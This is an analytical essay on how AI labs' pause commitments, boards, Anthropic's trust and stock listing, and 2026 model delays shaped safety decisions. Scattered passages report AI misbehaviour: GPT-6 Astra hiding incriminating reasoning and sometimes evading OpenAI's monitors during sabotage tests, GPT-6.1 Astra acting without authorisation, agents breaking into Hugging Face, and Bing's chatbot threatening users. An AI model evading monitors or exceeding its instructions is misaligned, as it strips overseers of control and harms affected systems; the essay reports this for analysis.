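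Critics accepted some of this reasoning but still objected. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the company's honesty and thought it was better to break a commitment openly than silently later. But he concluded that Anthropic had basically given up on hard barriers to releasing models and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive" and argued that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that from the start.

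The loss of trust could also affect other labs. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs stop racing only if each thinks the other is likely enough to stop. A lab that has withdrawn one promise to pause will find it harder to persuade rivals that it would keep another.

But Anthropic's conduct did not simply follow its written policy. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Amodei presented the company's actions as voluntary.

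### How the policies spread

Anthropic was the first to publish a promise to pause, but it credited the idea to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and to ARC Evals, a group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Other companies soon adopted rules for stopping.

| Date | Policy | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Pause scaling or delay release if safeguards fall behind |
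| December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Do not release models above "medium" risk, or develop models above "high" risk further, after counting safeguards |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Put release or development on hold, or add other protections, if safeguards are not ready |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul | Do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's own thresholds |
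| February 2025 | Meta's Frontier AI Framework | Stop development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk that the company cannot reduce |

Anthropic claims that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed it with similar rules "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and DeepMind eight. OpenAI's speed is consistent with imitation, but also with shared professional standards, since researchers at both labs had been discussing such rules and several of Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI.

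Most companies published their frameworks later, probably more because of governments than because of Anthropic's example. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. By November 2025 at least twelve companies had one, more than double the number at the start of the year (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). That means only about five had one at the start of 2025, fifteen months after Anthropic published its policy. If companies had mainly been copying Anthropic, more of them would probably have published one in 2024.

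The Seoul commitments put diplomatic pressure on companies but had no legal force. Since then, laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice have made frameworks harder to abandon. But California's law lets each company set its own thresholds, so a company can comply with a fairly weak framework.

### When a rival takes the risk first

The labs also adopted similar ways out of their promises. In a footnote added to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own model would then add little to the existing risk. If it did lower them, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act.

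Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether other companies took similar precautions. In April 2025 OpenAI said that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

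Anthropic's old promise to pause had an exception in a footnote, so it was less absolute than its critics remember. In 2026 the company moved the exception into the main policy and widened it. The critics still have a point, since few readers of the main promise would have guessed that a footnote could undo it.

The three clauses appeared within seven months, and Anthropic's came first. The other two labs may have copied it, or all three may have responded to the same competition. Either way, this is hard to reconcile with a simple "race to the top", because the most cautious lab moved towards a looser rule before its rivals did.

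By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute found, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Some cited competitors' conduct. The finding agrees with what Anthropic wrote about its own policy. All four labs moved in the same direction, even though leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the extinction statement and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had not.

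### Amodei's argument from recruiting

Amodei says good practices spread between companies, and his evidence comes from recruiting. He asks recruits to tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have mentioned it. He thinks customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The effect is strongest when Anthropic leads, he says, but leading also speeds up the whole field.

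Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but notes that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, because the company hires for cultural fit. Rivals may then overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. He thinks the result is usually good, but it would rest partly on this misunderstanding. He also objects that Anthropic encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to be responsible, which does more harm than good if even Anthropic's precautions are inadequate.

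The account comes from Amodei alone, and he names no practice that spread this way. Even if he is right, competition for recruits can only make a rival adopt a practice that would hurt it less than losing the people it would otherwise lose. Publishing a safety framework easily qualifies. Halting a frontier model for months while competitors continue probably doesn't, even if many engineers admire the promise to do so.

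### What the rivals kept

Some practices more demanding than paperwork did spread, whether labs copied them or developed them independently. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that these safeguards included better security, limits on use and real-time monitoring. Such measures cost money and sometimes block legitimate users, but the labs could adopt them while continuing to release models.

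The power to stop a release spread less well. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' ability to overrule the company's internal safety advisers. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release, so the thresholds are effectively optional. These are signs of decoupling, although outsiders can't see how often safety staff prevail in private.

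Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but had not published full safety frameworks by the summer of 2026, more than a year after the deadline, when the institute was still urging them to do so. Neither company had a leader known for fearing an AI catastrophe, but xAI, whose leader does fear one, published only a weak framework.

An earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments on AI made to the White House in 2023, covers more companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen of the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping their commitments. They earned about half the available points on average, and OpenAI came first with 83 percent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies got zero. Some of those companies may have had good security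 that they didn't disclose. But weight security is one of the most expensive precautions a lab can take, and the public had almost no way to check it.

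## Who can overrule a leader: OpenAI's board in 2023 and Anthropic's stock listing in 2026

A chief executive who wants to keep a costly promise needs the support of the people who can replace him or cut off his funding. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back within five days because staff and investors had sided with him. In 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public under a charter that denies those shareholders control. Its founders have more protection from investors than most executives do, but they have also committed the company to spend about $900 billion on computing.

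### How investors reach a lab's decisions

Labs need far more computing power than their revenue has so far paid for. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, while its 2025 revenue was $4.58 billion. Investors who dislike a lab's caution can put pressure on it without a majority of votes by staying out of the next funding round, and a lab that expects this may change its plans in advance. Cloud companies that both invest in a lab and supply its computing power have a second way to put pressure on it.

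Labs pay staff partly in shares, so staff, like other investors, lose money when a decision lowers the company's value. Rivals are also eager to hire them.

A company's board of directors formally controls it, and hires and fires the chief executive. Large investors often negotiate a seat on the board. Directors of an ordinary American company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, while directors of a nonprofit must serve its stated purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual structures so that their directors could put other goals ahead of profit.

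### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it created a company to raise money, which the nonprofit's board controlled. OpenAI capped investors' returns and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive. They were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They said Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. They also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman, and he resigned the same day.

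The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman. But by Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. OpenAI's staff then threatened in a letter to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all OpenAI employees. The threat was credible because Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, so most of the staff could have resumed their work at Microsoft without the nonprofit.

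OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, because OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They had also heard almost no explanation for his dismissal. According to their letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That may have been legally correct for directors of a nonprofit, but it was unlikely to persuade people who were about to lose their employer.

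### The dispute over the reasons

The evidence is mixed on whether investors defeated a board that wanted more caution. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

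Toner emphasized different points in a May 2024 interview. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years, had not told it in advance about ChatGPT's release, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence had come from one colleague, the technology chief Mira Murati. He also testified that the directors had discussed a merger with Anthropic during the crisis.

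These accounts are largely compatible. A board can't oversee safety tests if it can't trust what its chief executive tells it about them, even if no particular model alarms it. But the dismissal was not a decision to halt a dangerous model, so it can't show how staff and investors would have responded to such a decision. The board might also have kept more of the staff's support if it had explained itself.

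The OpenAI episode shows that a board's legal authority gives it little power if the staff can leave together and another company will pay for their computers. Investors and staff used their power to protect a chief executive from a board whose duty was to the mission. They might not protect one whose caution was reducing the value of their shares.

### OpenAI's new structure

Investors later pressed for ordinary shares in OpenAI. In March 2025, the company announced a funding round of up to $40 billion. SoftBank, the main investor, could reduce its contribution if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, limited the restructuring. In May, after talks with them, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

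OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, Microsoft about 27 percent, and staff and other investors the rest. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can stop a model's release. On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission.

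The Foundation therefore has the formal power to overrule Altman, much as the old board did. But it would face the same difficulty if staff and investors resisted, and at the start nearly all its directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The agreement with the attorneys general may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to list the company at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask to modify the agreement. Altman has since said that OpenAI postponed its listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today.

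### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a *public benefit corporation* from early on, meaning a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people it affects and with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors may sacrifice some profit, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them over how they strike the balance. Anthropic wrote that it did not consider this legal freedom sufficient.

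In 2023 Anthropic therefore created the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a small group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust would gain the power over time to elect a majority of the directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* by Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who had advised Anthropic as its outside lawyers. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. In October 2026 they added Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

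In April 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, which gave the Trust a majority of four of the seven directors. It lost that majority the next month, when one of the four resigned. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the seat was still vacant on 7 October, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. During those months, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted him if his sister Daniela and the investors' director had sided with him.

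Who can abolish the Trust matters as much as who can appoint its trustees. In June, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the Trust. loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it was in the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the later prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust can protect Anthropic's mission better from outside investors than from the people who run the company.

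### Who votes after the listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential investors, on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and existing shareholders | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
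| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Together, the Trust and the founders can elect every director, whatever the public shareholders want. Selling more shares to the public doesn't reduce the founders' 50.1 percent. The Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy and cannot itself dismiss Amodei, but it can choose directors who would dismiss him.

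Amodei needs the support of at least three of the other six founders to decide how the founders' votes are cast, because each continuing founder has one vote on that decision, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. A deadlock would therefore give public investors influence they otherwise lack.

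The founders' control can also end. If fewer than three of them remain in the founders' company for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the founders' and employees' special shares (IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*). The Trust would then matter much more. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust is more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

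### What investors accepted

In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at the expense of near-term shareholder value (NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). The warning is partly ordinary legal caution, but it also helps a leader who wants to hold back a model, because shareholders who sue over the lost revenue will have trouble claiming they weren't warned.

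Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public benefit status. If they did, other buyers more than made up for it. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83, above its offered range of $70 to $78, and demand was nearly seven times the supply. Investors may have expected caution to be profitable in the long run, or they may not have expected Anthropic to be very cautious. Mowshowitz favours something like the second explanation. He thinks Anthropic used the prospectus to play down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

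Trading began on 19 November, and the sale closed the next day. Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares, according to Anthropic (2026), for about $93.5 billion. A private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia raised another $26 billion, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*.

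### The computing bill

Much of that money will go back to companies like these. Anthropic has disclosed about $900.9 billion in commitments for computing and infrastructure, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price*. Over $70 billion is due within twelve months and more than $450 billion by 2030. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes some of the contracts, in which Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Anthropic therefore depends on a direct rival for some of its computing power.

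Strategic partners with non-voting shares can't vote in board elections, but they can still refuse to renew a contract or raise the price. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023. Suppliers depend on Anthropic too, since one that has built data centres for it would lose a huge customer if the two fell out.

These bills limit Anthropic more the longer it holds back, but it can afford a delay of a few months. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing and private sale raised roughly $117 billion more before fees. Together, these sums would cover the next twelve months of computing commitments more than three times over, even without any revenue.

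A freeze of several years would be much harder. If revenue stayed at October's annual rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would take in about $243 billion over three years. With its cash, it would have roughly $490 billion, only a little more than its computing commitments to 2030, leaving almost nothing for salaries or other costs. Revenue would also probably fall as customers moved to rivals' newer models. These are rough sums, and Anthropic might renegotiate contracts or rent out spare capacity, but they suggest that it has gained time in exchange for having to grow.

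### Senator Warren's questions

Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026) describes a letter to Amodei in which Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the listing could increase the danger. She argued that a huge injection of public money would speed up a technology that Anthropic itself calls potentially catastrophic. She also warned that stock index providers had dropped their waiting periods for new companies, so funds holding Americans' retirement savings would have to buy the shares even if they were overpriced.

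She asked ten questions and wanted answers by 3 November. The questions covered whether Anthropic's safety controls matched its models' abilities, how the listing would affect the risks, and why the company had made spending commitments it could not cancel. She also asked how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to the company (杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, "Anthropic faces two inquiries in one day").

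Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* reports that on 18 November, the day Anthropic set its price, Warren said the company "fails to answer for the potential threats to Americans' retirements" and to the financial system. It is unclear whether she meant that Anthropic had not replied or that its reply had not satisfied her. The Securities and Exchange Commission cleared the offering the same day. The commission's job is to check disclosure to investors, so its approval is not evidence either way on whether the listing makes AI safer.

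### More freedom or less?

On one reading, Anthropic's charter gives a leader who fears AI unusually wide managerial discretion. Public shareholders can't dismiss Amodei for delaying a model, the law lets his directors weigh humanity's interests, and Anthropic has warned buyers of its stock in writing. Anthropic delayed a model within days of listing, which fits this reading.

On the other reading, the need for capital cancels out what the charter provides. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers five possible checks on Anthropic's next training run (its scaling policy, its customers, its computing partners, its public shareholders and the Trust) and argues that only the Trust might still work. The founders' wealth adds to the pressure. Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion at the listing price, so a ten percent fall would cost him around $2 billion, though someone that rich can also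 afford to ignore the loss.

The first reading is stronger for short delays and the second for long ones. But voting control only lets leaders act on their beliefs; it doesn't make them cautious. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and opposes a coordinated slowdown. Amodei supports one, yet according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow frontier AI development on its own and would lose to rivals if it failed to make AI improve AI. The founders chose that plan while their voting majority was secure, so public shareholders could not have imposed it on them.

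## Finished models held back or rushed out

Anthropic's founders have the votes to put safety ahead of sales, but how a lab handles a finished model is more direct evidence of whether it does so, because the lab could already be selling it. Between April and November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each said they had delayed or restricted a model for safety reasons. Their leaders disagree about how dangerous AI is, so fear of catastrophe alone can't explain why they acted alike. In the cases where the length of the restriction is known, the public waited two to nine weeks.

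### Before 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. Some researchers called this hype. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

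His own company later held back a model too. Anthropic wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and won the public's attention. Anthropic began selling Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk. Anthropic probably gave up a great deal by waiting, but it can't have known how much, because few people in mid-2022 expected a chatbot to become a mass product.

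ChatGPT's success made rivals hurry. Within ten weeks of its release, Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft added one to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft soon had to limit the length of Bing's conversations because the chatbot insulted and threatened some users.

By 2025 some labs were cutting their testing short. In April of that year, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing its model card, and xAI launched Grok 4 without one.

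Anthropic was also under pressure. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model could help people create biological weapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Anthropic released it on 24 February, so any delay was short. Further tests may have settled the staff's concern. Still, under the same leader, Anthropic had held back one model for most of a year when it had no customers, and released another within days of a warning when it had many.

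### What the labs withheld in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Axios reports that some of those flaws had gone unnoticed in widely used programs for nearly two decades. Anthropic restricted the model to a group of more than 40 organisations that maintain critical software, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, and committed $100 million in usage credits, according to Startup Intros (2026). Anthropic intended the restriction to give the software industry time to prepare.

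Nine weeks later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricted access to another version, Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, according to the information site mythos.one, but Fable 5 passes high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its model GPT-6 Astra and expanded safety testing. It told Axios that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in the model (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached its Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

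OpenAI released Astra two days later anyway, arguing that its safeguards were now good enough. When people tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulated hacking exercise with decoy targets, Sol went after the decoys in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to attempt certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. A more cautious lab with the same results might have waited longer.

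On 28 September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont calls the decision a delay, but the Otago Daily Times headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), suggests that the release was cancelled.

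Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to vetted cybersecurity experts. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. The company said early testers' feedback would help it strengthen the safeguards. It opened the model to developers and paying subscribers 13 days later.

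Meta's delay of Muse is the hardest case to assess. In his 15 September post about it, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduces, Zuckerberg gave no dates and did not describe any test that Muse had failed.

In November Anthropic held back models again. Amodei wrote that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). CyberScoop treats this pause and Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model as one decision, but Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* treats them as separate.

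| Model | Key dates in 2026 | Stated ground | Who had access | Length of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Announced 7 April | Finds and exploits software flaws | 40+ organisations that maintain critical software | Nine weeks until the public got Fable 5; Mythos 5 stayed restricted |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Slowed by 7 August, released 3 September | Critical hacking ability, unauthorised actions | Selected organisations, then paying users; advanced hacking work for a few testers | About four weeks; longer for advanced hacking work |
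| Muse (Meta) | Delay disclosed 15 September | Safety and security | Not stated | "Several months" |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Held back 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour | No public release | No new date given at the time |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Announced 30 September | Misuse, especially for hacking | Vetted cyber defenders, then paying users | 13 days |
| New frontier models (Anthropic) | Pause disclosed 30 November | Misuse classifiers too weak | No general release | Until the classifiers improve |

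### What waiting cost

Amodei called Anthropic's delays costly, but none of the labs published an estimate of the sales it lost to delays. At October's annual rate of $81 billion, Anthropic was taking in about $6.75 billion a month. If a withheld model would have raised sales by a tenth, each month of delay would have cost roughly $675 million, which is less than 0.3 percent of the cash Anthropic held after its listing.

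The other delays probably cost the companies less money than it seems. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra while it held back an upgrade to it. Google lost 13 days of sales, though customers presumably made some of those purchases later. Google had already lost much more time to other setbacks. It had dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro, which its chief executive had promised for June, and Argon followed months of delays, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. CNA mentions no safety reason for either setback, so a cancelled or late model isn't necessarily a sign of caution.

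A longer delay would be better evidence of whether leaders' beliefs can outweigh competition. OpenAI and Google could each delay a release by a few weeks without losing many customers, particularly when their rivals were also holding models back. The table includes no case of a lab keeping a finished model off the market for a year while a competitor sold an equally good one.

### Marketing or a shortage of chips?

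A lab that says its model is too dangerous to sell is also telling customers how powerful it is. Google's launch of Argon is the easiest to explain this way. In the summary of his announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said the model was "rolling out soon", and Google advertised a serious flaw it had found in hospital software. Two weeks of exclusive access followed by an introductory price would suit an ordinary product launch. But after the wide release, Google still reserved a version without cyber guardrails for vetted defenders, which it didn't need to do for publicity.

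The marketing explanation fits Mythos Preview less well. Simon Willison, an independent software developer with no obvious reason to promote Anthropic, thought that restricting the model to security researchers sounded necessary. He noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The companies that maintain those programs can check whether the flaws are real, so an invented danger would be easy to expose.

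The publicity explanation fits GPT-6.1 Astra worst of all. A business that wants an agent to handle its files won't be drawn to one that exceeds its instructions. And the Wall Street Journal broke the story, which suggests that OpenAI hadn't planned a publicity campaign around it. But the news came the day before a White House meeting on AI and Altman's speech to software developers, when it was useful to look responsible.

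A shortage of computing power could also lead a lab to limit access to a model and give safety as the reason. Anthropic was so short of capacity that it rented some from a direct rival, and Mythos Preview seems to have been expensive to run. mythos.one lists an unconfirmed price of $25 per million input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, 12.5 times Argon's introductory price.

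But a company that is short of chips can raise its price until demand falls. It doesn't need to check whether its customers defend software, and it would be odd for it to give away $100 million of use. Anthropic later offered Fable 5 to everyone but kept back the version that answers dangerous questions. Scarcity explains that restriction badly, because a question about hacking doesn't necessarily take more computing power than one about tax law. OpenAI increased its computing costs by monitoring all of Astra's tool use outside the company. A shortage may still be one reason Mythos Preview's first audience was small.

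Anthropic answers such doubts by saying that it may "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", according to a spokesperson quoted in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Zuckerberg, by contrast, presents Meta's delay as good business rather than a sacrifice, because he expects customers to reward well-behaved agents.

### Why different leaders made similar choices

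Shared danger thresholds explain much of the pattern. Mythos Preview, Astra and Argon could all find serious flaws in other people's software, and each lab gave early or special access to people who defend software. If any lab that tested for this ability would restrict a model that had it, the labs would have imposed restrictions in the order they built such models. Anthropic would then have moved first, in April, because it was the first to build one, and its leader's beliefs would not have decided the date.

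Imitation probably helped make the labs' responses similar. Project Glasswing, OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Google's Fairwind programme all give trusted defenders abilities that ordinary customers don't get, and Glasswing was running months before OpenAI restricted Astra. But OpenAI had already treated a model as highly capable at hacking, and added safeguards, in February. Security researchers have also long told a program's maintainers about a flaw before telling the public, so labs that hire from that profession could have arrived at similar schemes without copying one another.

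The American government gave AI labs another reason to be careful. Axios reports that Mythos Preview prompted the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. By September, Google was taking part in a voluntary process that gave the government access to powerful models before release. Labs might have expected binding rules if they ignored the government's concerns.

Liability matters most for models that act on their own. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar"* (2026) describes Muse as a personal AI agent and reports that Zuckerberg cites liability as one reason for labs to take care. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, no executive could treat an agent exceeding its instructions as a remote danger. The company that built such an agent might have to pay for the damage, which gives even a leader who isn't worried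 about AI safety a good reason to delay releasing one.

The evidence for leaders' beliefs is weaker. Hassabis, the most worried of Google's leaders, had stepped aside as DeepMind's chief executive a few weeks before Google restricted Argon, though he almost certainly still had some influence. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work on its models in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. A simple ranking of leaders by fear would not have predicted that OpenAI, rather than Anthropic, would pause.

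Anthropic's November pause is the best candidate for a case where a lab gave something up to act differently from the others. The pause followed the company's own standard, had no end date, and came around the time Anthropic joined the stock market. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that the shares fell below their listing price on 24 November. But Amodei didn't name the models he was holding back, and Eadicicco notes that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months. Without names and dates, outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up.

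These cases also leave out labs that restricted nothing. Carelessness is harder to count than caution because people notice when a company announces a delay, but may not notice when one releases a dangerous model without comment.

### Models the public can't use

A lab that withholds a model from customers can still use it to write code and do research. More than two dozen sources told Mills about arguments inside and around Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Staff also feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

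Keeping such models inside the labs has its own risks. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack. *Beware delaying public deployment* considers delaying releases long enough that defenders always have better models than attackers. It warns that this would take discipline and be very expensive, and that a sudden jump in the capabilities available to the public might leave society less prepared than steady releases would.

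Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company had also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while strengthening its monitoring. Delaying internal use is a bigger sacrifice than restricting a launch. A lab that only delays sales loses revenue, but it can still use the model to build the next one and may not fall behind its competitors.

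## What leaders did after saying they would slow down if others did

In 2026 several AI leaders said they would accept slower progress if their rivals slowed down too. A lab that delays training its next model risks falling behind in both research and sales. By early December no law or agreement limited how fast any American lab could advance, so the labs' actions up to then show how much their leaders would slow down without one.

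### From pausing to pacing

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei said they would prefer a pause if everyone paused. Anthropic put a similar condition in writing on 4 June in its report *When AI builds itself*. Axios reports that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. But according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critic's blog post on Tech Trenches, Anthropic would itself pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same.

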